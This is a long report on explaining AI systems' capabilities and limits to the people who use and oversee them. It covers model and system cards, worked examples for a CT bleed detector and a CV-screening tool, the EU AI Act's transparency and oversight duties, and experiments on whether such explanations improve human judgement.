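*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses more than 150 recommendations from industry and research into 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tried out on 20 products. The first two are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. Another is to notify users when the system's capabilities change. The guidelines are for designers, so they describe what a product should convey and leave the designer to find the facts. One participant thought a music app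 followed the second guideline because it introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like". That wording may be enough for choosing a song, but a radiologist needs a numerical measure of how well the system performs.

A model card is a short record, one or two pages in the original proposal, that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed sections on intended use, relevant groups and conditions, metrics and thresholds, test data, training data, results by group, ethical considerations and caveats. These cover much of the list above. The seven kinds of reader they named include model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, and people the model affects, but not people who work with the outputs all day.

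A model card describes a model, not the product as the hospital has set it up, so it can't cover whether the radiologist sees flags before or after she reads the scan, which threshold the hospital chose, or whom she should call. The card also gives results as metrics. Cai and colleagues suggest that card writers turn these into strategies people can act on, but those who write for experts have little reason to do that.

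Practice has also drifted from the proposal. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The cards averaged 1,129 words, and 12 had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. That content can be hard to find. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 section names in the documents for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards, with usage information under 97 labels. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

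System cards were at first aimed more at users. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced one to help "everyday users" understand the system that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta acknowledged that the card would need continuous updating because such systems change constantly, and that one card may not be equally relevant to everyone who reads it.

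AI companies now use the same name for a very different document. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) opens with the company's pre-release tests, starting with those under its own policy for managing severe risks. An earlier card is 232 pages long, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. These documents contain much that helps someone judge whether a company should have released a model, along with some facts that ordinary users need. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) explains near the start that the generally available version has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. But a person checking a model's summary of a contract can't be expected to search 232 pages for the two or three that are relevant to summaries.

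*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes most system cards for focusing on the model, leaving out the rest of the system, and not recording which safety incidents the developers have fixed in the current release. It calls for a running record of updates and repaired faults, like a software change log. The paper is mainly concerned with security staff, but its criticism also applies to overseers, because an overseer who has been working around a fault would want to know that it's been fixed.

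Each of these documents has some use to an overseer. A hospital should consult them when it writes its own explanation, and someone there then has to select the relevant material, translate it and add the local facts.

### Choosing what to leave out

Cabrera and colleagues propose choosing behaviour descriptions that are actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps the user decide whether to override the system and what to do instead. A simple one is quick to read and easy to remember. A significant one covers only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences.

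The same tests apply to the rest of a contextual explanation. The neural network's architecture fails the first test because knowing it would not change what a radiologist does. A table of sensitivity by slice thickness, scanner and age group might pass the first test but fail the second. A tendency to mark one harmless kind of cyst, seen twice in 2,000 scans, fails the third. Because missing a bleed in the ventricles can do so much harm, a tendency to miss them passes the third test even if such bleeds are rare.

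Ignoring the tests can overload people with information. Cabrera and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw more of a model's inner workings became worse at spotting its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which people who constantly see warnings start to ignore them. Gu and colleagues reached a similar view from their work with pathologists, who are often short of time. The benefit of any extra information has to outweigh the effort of reading it.

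Alert fatigue builds up quickly as notices are added. If a notice appears on 10% of scans, a radiologist may well read it. With five such notices for unrelated conditions, 41% of scans would carry at least one (1 − 0.9⁵), and she may learn to ignore them even if each is accurate and useful by itself.

A hospital can estimate whether a notice is worth its place. Suppose it has tested the invented bleed detector on 2,000 of its own scans, with these results:

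| | Clear scans | Blurred scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Scans with a bleed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Bleeds missed | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| False flags | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Unflagged scans | 1,483 | 147 | 1,630 |
| Unflagged scans for each missed bleed | 494 | 21 | 163 |

A warning on every unflagged scan would appear 1,630 times and cover all 10 missed bleeds. Limiting it to blurred unflagged scans would reduce that to 147 warnings, 9% as many, and still cover seven of the missed bleeds. About 1 in 21 of these warnings would be on a scan that contains a bleed. The onboarding is a better place to address the other three misses.

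Applying the three tests makes an explanation less complete, but some readers need the full detail. A senior colleague auditing the tool might want the architecture, the slice-thickness table and the cyst. The explanation should keep such details available without making the radiologist read through them.

### When to give each part

A fact that is useful at one moment can be clutter at another. Amershi and colleagues group their guidelines into those that apply at the start, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. The four moments that matter for explaining an AI system to its users and overseers are before first use, alongside the output, after an update, and on request.

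| Item | Main moment | Also |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | Before first use | Beside the output, if the software recognises an excluded case |
| Inputs | Before first use | On request |
| What the output means | Before first use | Beside the output, in the wording of the label |
| Performance, test population, threshold | Before first use, as a few counts | In full on request; after an update or a change of threshold |
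| Performance by subgroup | On request | Before first use, for the largest differences |
| Known failure patterns | Before first use, with examples | In refreshers |
| Conditions that degrade performance | Beside the output, when one applies | Before first use |
| What nobody has tested | Before first use | Beside the output, when the case is of that kind |
| Changes since the last version | After an update | On request, as a full history |
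| What to do in doubt | Before first use | Beside the output, together with any warning |

A fact that applies to one output but not to most others should appear beside that output. Facts that apply to every output should come before first use, because repeating them each time would only tire readers.

Some evidence suggests that onboarding alone is not enough. One pathologist in the study by Cai and colleagues found it hard to absorb the slides without having seen the system at work. All participants received a short summary every week, yet only nine of the 17 who completed the feedback mentioned the advice about the two mildest grades. With the AI, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly and the other eight 72%. Without it, the two groups did about equally well (71% and 69%). Remembering the advice may have helped, but the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and people who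 remember advice may also pay more attention to an AI system's output. Cai and colleagues suggest building refreshers into daily work, so that users see the information when they need it.

Beyond that, there is little evidence on timing. Cabrera and colleagues note that a designer could show behaviour descriptions on every case, only on extreme ones, or only during training, but they don't try to settle which is best. The table is therefore a reasonable starting point that a hospital should adjust after seeing what its radiologists read.

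Faas and colleagues suggest showing the AI grader's average certainty for each type of exercise beside its output. This might give overseers a better sense of the grader's strengths and weaknesses than a certainty score for every answer. They also suggest leaving out the "accept" button, so that overseers don't feel obliged to judge each grade in turn. They have not tested either suggestion.

### A specimen for the CT tool

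The hospital in the example could put all this into practice with three short texts. The product and the figures are invented, and the figures match the table of 2,000 scans above. Radiologists would read this introduction before using the tool:

> Version 2 of the bleed detector looks for fresh bleeding on head CT scans and moves scans it flags to the top of your worklist. It does not make a diagnosis or look for blocked vessels, tumours or fractures, so read every scan in full, flagged or not. It uses only the images from the current scan, so you need to weigh the patient's history, the referral and earlier scans yourself. We tested it on 2,000 of our adult emergency scans, 200 of them with a bleed according to two neuroradiologists. It flagged 370 scans, and 190 of those flags were right. Calcifications caused 70 of the 180 false flags, and movement caused 40. Of the 10 bleeds it missed,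 seven were on scans blurred by movement and three were thin bleeds under the brain's outer membrane. Nobody has tested it on children or on patients who had brain surgery in the past six weeks, so ignore its output for these patients. If you see a bleed that it has not flagged, go by your own reading. If it flags a scan and you see no bleed, check the marked area for calcification and compare it with an earlier scan. If you are still unsure, call the duty neuroradiologist. Please report missed bleeds with the button on the viewer.

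The introduction leaves out the threshold because its counts already reflect the one the hospital uses. The threshold, the results by scanner and age, and the uncertainty in each figure would be one click away. An auditor would need the uncertainty because seven misses among 20 bleeds are consistent with a true miss rate on blurred scans of anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

When a blurred scan has no flag, one line would appear beside it:

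> This scan is blurred. The detector missed 7 of 20 bleeds on blurred scans, so check it as if unscreened.

At this hospital, 10% of scans show a bleed. If the system doesn't flag a scan, the chance of a bleed falls to 0.2% when the scan is clear, but only to 4.8% when it is blurred.

When the provider releases a new version, the hospital would run it on the same 2,000 scans and send a notice:

> Version 3 of the bleed detector replaces version 2 on Monday. In our test it missed 8 bleeds instead of 10, and it raised 120 false flags instead of 180. It is better on blurred scans, where it missed 2 of 20 bleeds instead of 7. It is worse at finding blood in the ventricles, where it missed 5 of 20 bleeds and version 2 missed none. Please check the ventricles on every unflagged scan, even if the image is sharp.

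A notice with only the first paragraph would be accurate but would make the update look like purely an improvement. The figure of 7 in 20 in the line for blurred scans would also be out of date, so the hospital would have to revise the line, and might drop it altogether.

Unlike these texts, the sentence "AI can make mistakes", which many products display near their outputs, gives the radiologist no reason to look harder at a blurred scan than at a clear one, and no idea what kind of mistake to look for. It is true and simple, but she would see the same words on an unflagged clear scan, where the chance of a bleed is about 1 in 500, and on an unflagged blurred one, where it is about 1 in 21. The sentence might remind a newcomer that errors are possible. The section "Do people judge AI outputs better once they know the system's limits?" covers the experiments on whether such reminders change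 what people do.

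## What does the law require providers and deployers to explain, and to whom?

The European Union's AI Act makes much of the last section's list legally required, at least for systems it classes as high-risk. The duties form a chain. The maker of an AI model informs the company that builds a product on it, that company informs the organisation that buys the product, and the buyer informs its own staff and the people it makes decisions about. An overseer is near the end of the chain, so she may never learn a fact that someone left out earlier.

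Recruitment is a useful example because it involves every link. A hypothetical software company sells a tool that screens job applications. The tool passes each CV and the job advertisement to a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) made by another company. It then gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shortlists everyone who scores 70 or more. A bank buys the tool, and a recruiter in its HR department looks at the results and decides whom to interview. The software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, the recruiter is both user and overseer, and the applicants are the affected persons.

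The tool is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The recruiter's involvement doesn't change this because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement can't alter a system's purpose.

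| Who explains | To whom | What | Article | Applies to a recruitment tool from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Provider | What the model can and can't do | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use | 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider, through the system's design | Overseers | Limits, automation bias, how to interpret the output | 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer | Overseers | Training and support | 26(2) | 2 December 2027 |
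| Provider and deployer | Their own staff | General knowledge about AI | 4 | 2 February 2025 (weaker since 27 July 2026) |
| Deployer | Workers and applicants | That it uses a high-risk system on them | 26(7), 26(11) | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider or deployer | People who meet an AI system or its content | That it is AI | 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer | A person who objects to a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 86 | 2 August 2026, on paper |

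The 2027 dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. It changed Articles 4 and 25, postponed the high-risk duties, and left Articles 13, 14, 26, 53 and 86 as they were. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would normally include the hospital's bleed detector, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028.

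### From the model maker to the provider

Article 53 requires the model's maker to give companies that build on the model enough information for a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results, so the software company could receive everything on it and still not know whether the model assesses CVs in Polish as well as those in English.

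Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this kind of tool with developers and compliance staff at a bank. They describe Annex XII as a strict subset of a longer file that the model maker gives only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The longer file also covers the training process and the reasons for key design choices. A voluntary Code of Practice adds a form on which model makers can record known limitations, but Punzi and colleagues find that it largely keeps to what Annex XII and the longer file already cover. Model makers can also withhold trade secrets.

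This gap is less serious than it looks when the aim is to explain the tool to a recruiter. She needs to know how the tool behaves on her applicants' CVs, and the software company can measure that without seeing inside the model. It can run the tool on CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged and count the errors. Punzi and colleagues also suggest submitting simulated applicants to look for bias, and removing one item from a CV to see how the score changes.

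Such tests go out of date when the maker updates the model. Punzi and colleagues say these updates can make scores inconsistent, and advise providers to monitor for unusual output patterns. A provider that learns of an update only from customer complaints will have been giving out the wrong error rates until then.

Article 25(4) may help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The version of July 2026 names AI models explicitly, and a company that breaks the rule can be fined. The software company could use the agreement to ask for notice of every model update. It may not get this, because the model makers hold most of the expertise and bargaining power, as Punzi and colleagues point out. The AI Office is supposed to recommend template contract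 terms but had not published any when they wrote their paper.

The bank faces a different problem if its recruiters paste CVs into a general-purpose assistant instead of using a purchased recruitment tool. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, so the bank would have to write the instructions for use itself. The amended article requires the assistant's original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough for that, and the bank would then have a provider's duties without knowing the system as its original provider does.

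### What the provider must tell the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 13*, from an online edition of the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, sets out the software company's duties to the bank. The company must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Article 13(3) lists the minimum content of these instructions. The entries for the CV tool are invented.

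| Item | In plain words | For the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Who the provider is and how to reach it (or its representative in the EU) | The company's name and a contact for reporting errors |
| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | Ranking applicants for office jobs, but not assessing current staff |
| (b)(ii) | How accurate, robust and secure the system was in tests, by which measures, and what could change that | It shortlisted 150 of 200 suitable applicants, and it does worse on two-column CVs |
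| (b)(iii) | Circumstances of normal use or foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Rejecting everyone below 70 unread could shut out people who took time off to raise children |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, what the system can show to help explain an output | It marks the passages that raised or lowered the score |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, how well it works for particular groups | Results by age and sex, and for people writing in a second language |
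| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, what the input should be like, and relevant facts about the training and test data | Text files in English or Italian, tested on applications to three banks |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, what the deployer needs to interpret the output and use it properly | A score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance that the applicant is suitable |
| (c) | Changes that the provider had already planned when the system went through its initial conformity assessment (the check before sale) | It will add French CVs next year, with an expected level of accuracy |
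| (d) | The measures for human oversight, including technical aids to interpretation | Every shortlist comes with a random sample of rejected CVs to read |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Runs in a browser, with an update every quarter |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs | Each score has a date and a version number |

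Item (b)(ii) matters most to the recruiter. Suppose the software company tested its tool on 1,000 applications that a panel of experienced recruiters had read in full, with these results:

| | Plain layout | Two columns | All CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 95 | 5 | 100 |
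| Applicants not shortlisted | 661 | 89 | 750 |
| Suitable applicants among them | 36 | 14 | 50 |

The tool finds 75% of suitable applicants overall, but only 30% of those with two-column CVs, perhaps because it mixes up the columns when it extracts the text. An applicant left off the shortlist has about a 1 in 18 chance of being suitable if their CV is plain, and about a 1 in 6 chance if it has two columns. A provider that reported only the 75% would give a level of accuracy and a metric but would not comply, because the item also covers known circumstances that affect accuracy.

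Article 13(3) covers most of the ten items from the last section, but some of its wording is weak where readers most need help. The provider has to report results by group, describe its data and explain how to interpret the output only "when appropriate" or "where applicable", and it initially decides for itself when those conditions are met. The general requirement that deployers be able to interpret the output has no such qualifier, so a provider that left out the guidance on interpretation would still have to meet it.

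Other omissions are harder to repair. The list doesn't expressly require the provider to state what nobody has tested, or whose judgement counted as correct in the test. Item (c) covers only changes planned in advance. After an unplanned update, the old instructions would no longer be "correct", so the provider would have to revise them, but the list doesn't require a notice comparing the new version with the old one. It is also difficult to write instructions that are both concise and complete. The bank's compliance department may well prefer completeness, but a recruiter with a hundred applications to get through has little time to read long instructions.

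### What the overseer must be able to understand

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, from the same online edition, the provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. Two of these are the powers to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. The other three depend on knowledge, most of which comes from the information Article 13 requires.

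Point (a) is to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter can recognise an anomaly only if she knows what is normal. According to the instructions, the tool shortlisted 25% of applicants in the test. If it shortlists 8% one week, the tool may be misreading that week's files, or the advertisement may have attracted the wrong people.

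Under point (b) she must remain aware of automation bias. A general warning about it, like the sentence "AI can make mistakes", wouldn't help her decide when to look harder, but the error rates in the instructions would. If she skips every applicant who isn't on the shortlist, she passes over a suitable person about once in 18 plain CVs and once in six two-column ones. She might reasonably accept the first rate when she has far more suitable applicants than jobs, but object to the second.

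Point (c) is to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. For this she needs items (b)(iv), (b)(vii) and (d) of the instructions. Punzi and colleagues give feature importance (which parts of a CV counted most) and counterfactuals (what change would have altered the score) as examples of such tools. These are output explanations, so they have the problem that the Geneva heatmaps illustrated. If the tool lost half a CV when extracting the text, the passages it marked could accurately show what produced the score without showing her that the applicant's last job was missing. The words "for example" allow other kinds of help, so a provider that relied on output explanations alone would be reading point (c) narrowly.

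Whether a person can really do everything Article 14 expects is the subject of "Is an informed overseer enough?".

### What the deployer owes its staff and job applicants

The European Commission's *Article 26*, also from the online edition, requires the bank to use the system according to its instructions, so any limitation stated there is legally binding on the bank. If the software company writes that a person must read every two-column CV, the bank breaks the law by letting the tool reject one unread. This gives the provider a reason to disclose limits, since disclosure moves some responsibility to its customer. The provider also has a reason to list every restriction it can think of, which would make the important ones harder to find.

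The bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must ensure that the input data it controls suits the system's purpose, so it might ask applicants to use a plain layout. It must also monitor the system according to the instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think, perhaps from what its overseers have learned, that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

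Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. Until July 2026 it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of it, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". One reason the European Parliament and Council gave for the change was the burden on smaller companies. The measures must still take account of what staff already know and the context in which they will use the system. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published in November, tells employers they must ensure that employees have an appropriate understanding of how such systems function. That is good advice for a bank, but it is stricter than the amended law.

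People subject to these systems are entitled to much less information. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The second rule covers job applicants, and both rules would cover an employee who applies for a promotion. The articles require disclosure only of the system's use. A recital (an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself) adds that the notice to people affected by such decisions should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions involved and the right to an explanation.

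Article 50 also requires notices for certain kinds of AI, whether or not they are high-risk. If the CV tool had a chatbot that asked applicants about their experience, its provider would have to design it so that applicants knew they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious. The rule doesn't apply to a tool that scores CVs in the background. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, two weeks before the duties took effect. A notice that AI is involved does not replace a contextual explanation, as the first section explained.

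The guidelines do help identify the deployer. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary, deployers are those who take responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how they use it, even if they have no technical control over it. A company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The guidelines concern Article 50, but the Act has only one definition of a deployer, so the same reasoning should apply to recruitment. A bank that leaves the candidate search to an agency would probably not be the deployer of the agency's screening tool, but it probably would be if it chose the tool or set the threshold of 70.

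### When an applicant asks why

Article 86 gives people a right to have the deployer explain a decision, such as the bank's rejection of an applicant, if it meets two conditions. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, with a few exceptions. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

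The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

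For an applicant who scored 64, such an explanation might be that two more years in credit risk would have raised her score to 71. The software company can work this out by changing the CV and running it again. This is an output explanation, and a poor one if she did have those two years but the tool missed them because it misread the CV's columns. The bank's staff need to know that the tool makes this kind of error to give her an accurate explanation. Deployers therefore need a contextual explanation themselves before they can properly explain an individual decision.

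The two rights apply to different decisions. The data protection right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score counts as such a decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. If a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one consideration, her decisions would probably fall outside this right. Article 86 does not require a decision to be solely automated, so it can cover her decisions too.

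Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the July amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. But it concerns high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk was postponed. An applicant who asks the bank for an explanation before December 2027 will have a stronger claim if she can rely on data protection law.

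### Who has to make the overseer understand?

The Act requires the provider to inform the bank and the bank to appoint a competent recruiter. It does not clearly assign the task of turning the instructions into something this recruiter understands. The Act can be read in three ways on who must do this.

The task could belong to the provider, because Article 14 requires it to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits. If the software company ships 60 pages that only an engineer could follow, it has failed in this duty, however much training the bank offers. The provider also knows the tool best and designs the screen where the recruiter sees the scores.

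A provider would reply that Article 13 requires information to be comprehensible "to deployers", and the deployer here is the bank. Article 26 requires the bank to find people with the necessary training and leaves it free to organise its own resources for oversight. The provider has never met the recruiter and doesn't know what she understands about statistics, or whether she looks at the score before or after reading the CV. On this reading, the provider has done its part once a competent organisation could understand the instructions, and the bank must cover the rest through staff training.

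The text is best read as dividing the task between provider and deployer. Article 14(3) covers oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. Article 26(3) refers to "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The software company could therefore specify that recruiters should practise on ten sample CVs, two of them in two columns, and the bank would have to run the session. However, the provider may choose only built-in measures, in which case the instructions might not mention training.

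Even on this reading, nobody has to check whether the recruiter has understood. Article 14 requires that she be *able* to understand, and a provider could claim to have met that requirement by supplying a good manual, even if she never opened it. Article 26 requires "necessary" competence without setting a standard for it, and Article 4 now disclaims any guarantee. The software company could have proper instructions on file, and the bank could have a record that she attended a course, yet she could still believe that a candidate who scores 80 has an 80% chance of being suitable. A careful bank would require a one-page introduction from the provider in its contract and test its recruiters on a few cases itself.

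The drafting history explains some of the confusion. Article 13 of the Commission's 2021 proposal covered information for "users", which the European Parliament changed to "deployers" in its 2023 position. The 2021 draft already defined a user as a person or body using the system under its own authority, so the new word did not move the duty from one party to another, but it made clear that Article 13 is not addressed to the employee who operates the system. In commentary from before 2024, the "users" who are promised clear instructions are organisations like the bank. Under the 2021 draft, overseers were also expected to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final text says "properly understand the relevant" ones, which is more realistic but leaves more room for dispute.

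### Dates, guidelines and standards

The start dates for the high-risk duties are fixed. The European Parliament and Council chose them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the dates don't depend on when the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

Many tools may be exempt from the duties for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so if the software company lawfully sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it in 2029 without Article 13 instructions, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply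 by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A tool built on someone else's model may lose the exemption sooner, because replacing the model could well count as a significant change, though nobody has ruled on that yet.

Makers of AI in regulated products may also face lighter requirements. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for such products where other EU product law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. For the hospital's bleed detector, medical device rules could replace parts of Articles 13 and 14. This power does not cover the hospital's own duties under Article 26.

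Official guidance on the disputed points is still missing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out in May, more than three months after the deadline. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the guidance covers only whether a system is high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow. Legal 500 was still describing it as a draft in mid-November. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission intended to write separate guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. The July amendment also put Article 26 on the list of provisions that the guidelines must cover, together with Articles 8 to 15 and 25. The Commission will therefore have to address both the provider's and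 the deployer's side of the gap, and could specify who trains the recruiter.

Companies that follow a harmonised technical standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had published the first such reference under the Act, for a standard on quality management under Article 17. European standards bodies have also been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but until the Commission publishes a reference to it, providers have no official template for instructions that satisfy Articles 13 and 14.

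### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, divides duties between developers and deployers much as the EU does. Under the 2024 text, the developer of a high-risk system gives deployers a summary of its purpose, its known limitations, how it was evaluated, and how a person should monitor it in use. The developer must also supply anything else deployers reasonably need to understand the outputs and monitor the system for discrimination. The deployer tells people in plain language that it is using the system for an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must give the principal reasons and the system's part in them, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible, which is more specific than what Article 86 requires. The legislature moved the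 law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers intended to revise it again before then, so the 2024 text is useful as a model of how to divide the duties, but an employer would need to check the current statute before relying on it. (US rules on health software are covered in "Have the explanations required in health care been read and used?")

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties, although the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The law covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for judging job applicants. Businesses that supply such systems must tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI. They must also draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it, as far as this is technically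 feasible. They must arrange for people to supervise the system as well. The Korean law still uses the word "user", and defines a user as anyone who receives an AI product or service. A bank that buys a screening tool may therefore be the user the supplier has to inform, and the bank's recruiter would again depend on what the bank passes on.

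## Do people judge AI outputs better once they know the system's limits?

Sometimes they do. In the experiments so far, this knowledge helped most when people learned which kinds of cases the AI got wrong and could do better on those cases themselves. General warnings helped much less, as did facts people couldn't apply to the case in front of them.

The argument for contextual explanations assumes that telling people about a system corrects their mental models of it, and that people with corrected models make better decisions. Only trials can settle whether these assumptions hold. Most trials test both at once by telling some participants about the AI's limits but not others, then comparing their final answers. If the informed participants' answers are no better, it is often unclear whether they didn't take in the information or took it in but couldn't use it.

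### What counts as better judgement

Reading about a system's limits improves people's judgement if it helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. It may simply make them trust the system less, which isn't an improvement in itself. Someone who rejected every output would never accept a wrong one, but they would reject all the right ones too.

Suppose a radiologist checks 100 yes-or-no outputs, 20 of which are wrong. Overriding an output reverses it, which corrects a wrong output but introduces an error if the output was right. If she accepted all 100, 80 answers would be correct. The figures below are invented.

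| What she has read | Wrong outputs she overrides (of 20) | Right outputs she overrides (of 80) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | 81 |
| A vague warning | 10 | 24 | 66 |
| A specific explanation | 12 | 6 | 86 |

After the vague warning, she catches twice as many errors but also overrides 24 correct outputs, so she ends up with 15 fewer correct answers. After the specific explanation, she catches 12 errors and overrides only two more correct outputs than she did at the start. A researcher who counted only caught errors would consider both messages successful.

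The vague warning leads her to override 50% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the right ones. This does so much damage because there are four times as many right outputs as wrong ones. If half of all outputs were wrong, the same rates would leave her with 60 correct answers, as many as with no warning. If only five were wrong, even her rates with the specific explanation would leave about 91 correct, fewer than the 95 she would get by accepting everything. So a warning can look harmless in an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time, even if it would do real damage with a more accurate system.

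These totals count all errors equally. If accepting a wrong output did more than four times as much harm as overriding a right one, the vague warning would be better than nothing. The specific explanation would still be better than the vague warning, because it leaves fewer errors of both kinds.

Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as something people do rather than something they feel, so a questionnaire about trust can't measure it. The simplest behavioural measure is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, but this also counts people who had already reached the same answer on their own. To avoid that, researchers can ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then count how often they switch to it. For numerical answers, researchers can calculate how far people move toward the AI's answer. Someone who first guesses 400, sees the AI's answer of 600 and settles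 on 500 has moved half the distance, a "weight of advice" of 0.5.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) use only the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. They divide the rate at which people adopt good advice by the rate at which they adopt bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, and a higher ratio means they can tell the difference to some extent.

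Even this ratio can mislead, because it doesn't account for how common wrong outputs are. If we count every output the radiologist accepts as advice she adopts, her ratio starts at 1.27, because she accepts 95% of the right outputs and 75% of the wrong ones. After the vague warning it rises to 1.40, although her correct answers fall from 81 to 66. After the specific explanation it is 2.31. A trial should therefore report final accuracy as well.

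### Telling people which cases the AI gets wrong

The two most direct tests date from 2023. One used invented AI answers and the other used models that are now old, so the tests are better evidence of how people use information about limits than of how well people would judge a current system's outputs.

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions on 225 online workers. Each participant labelled 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the AI's answers plus descriptions of where it did badly.

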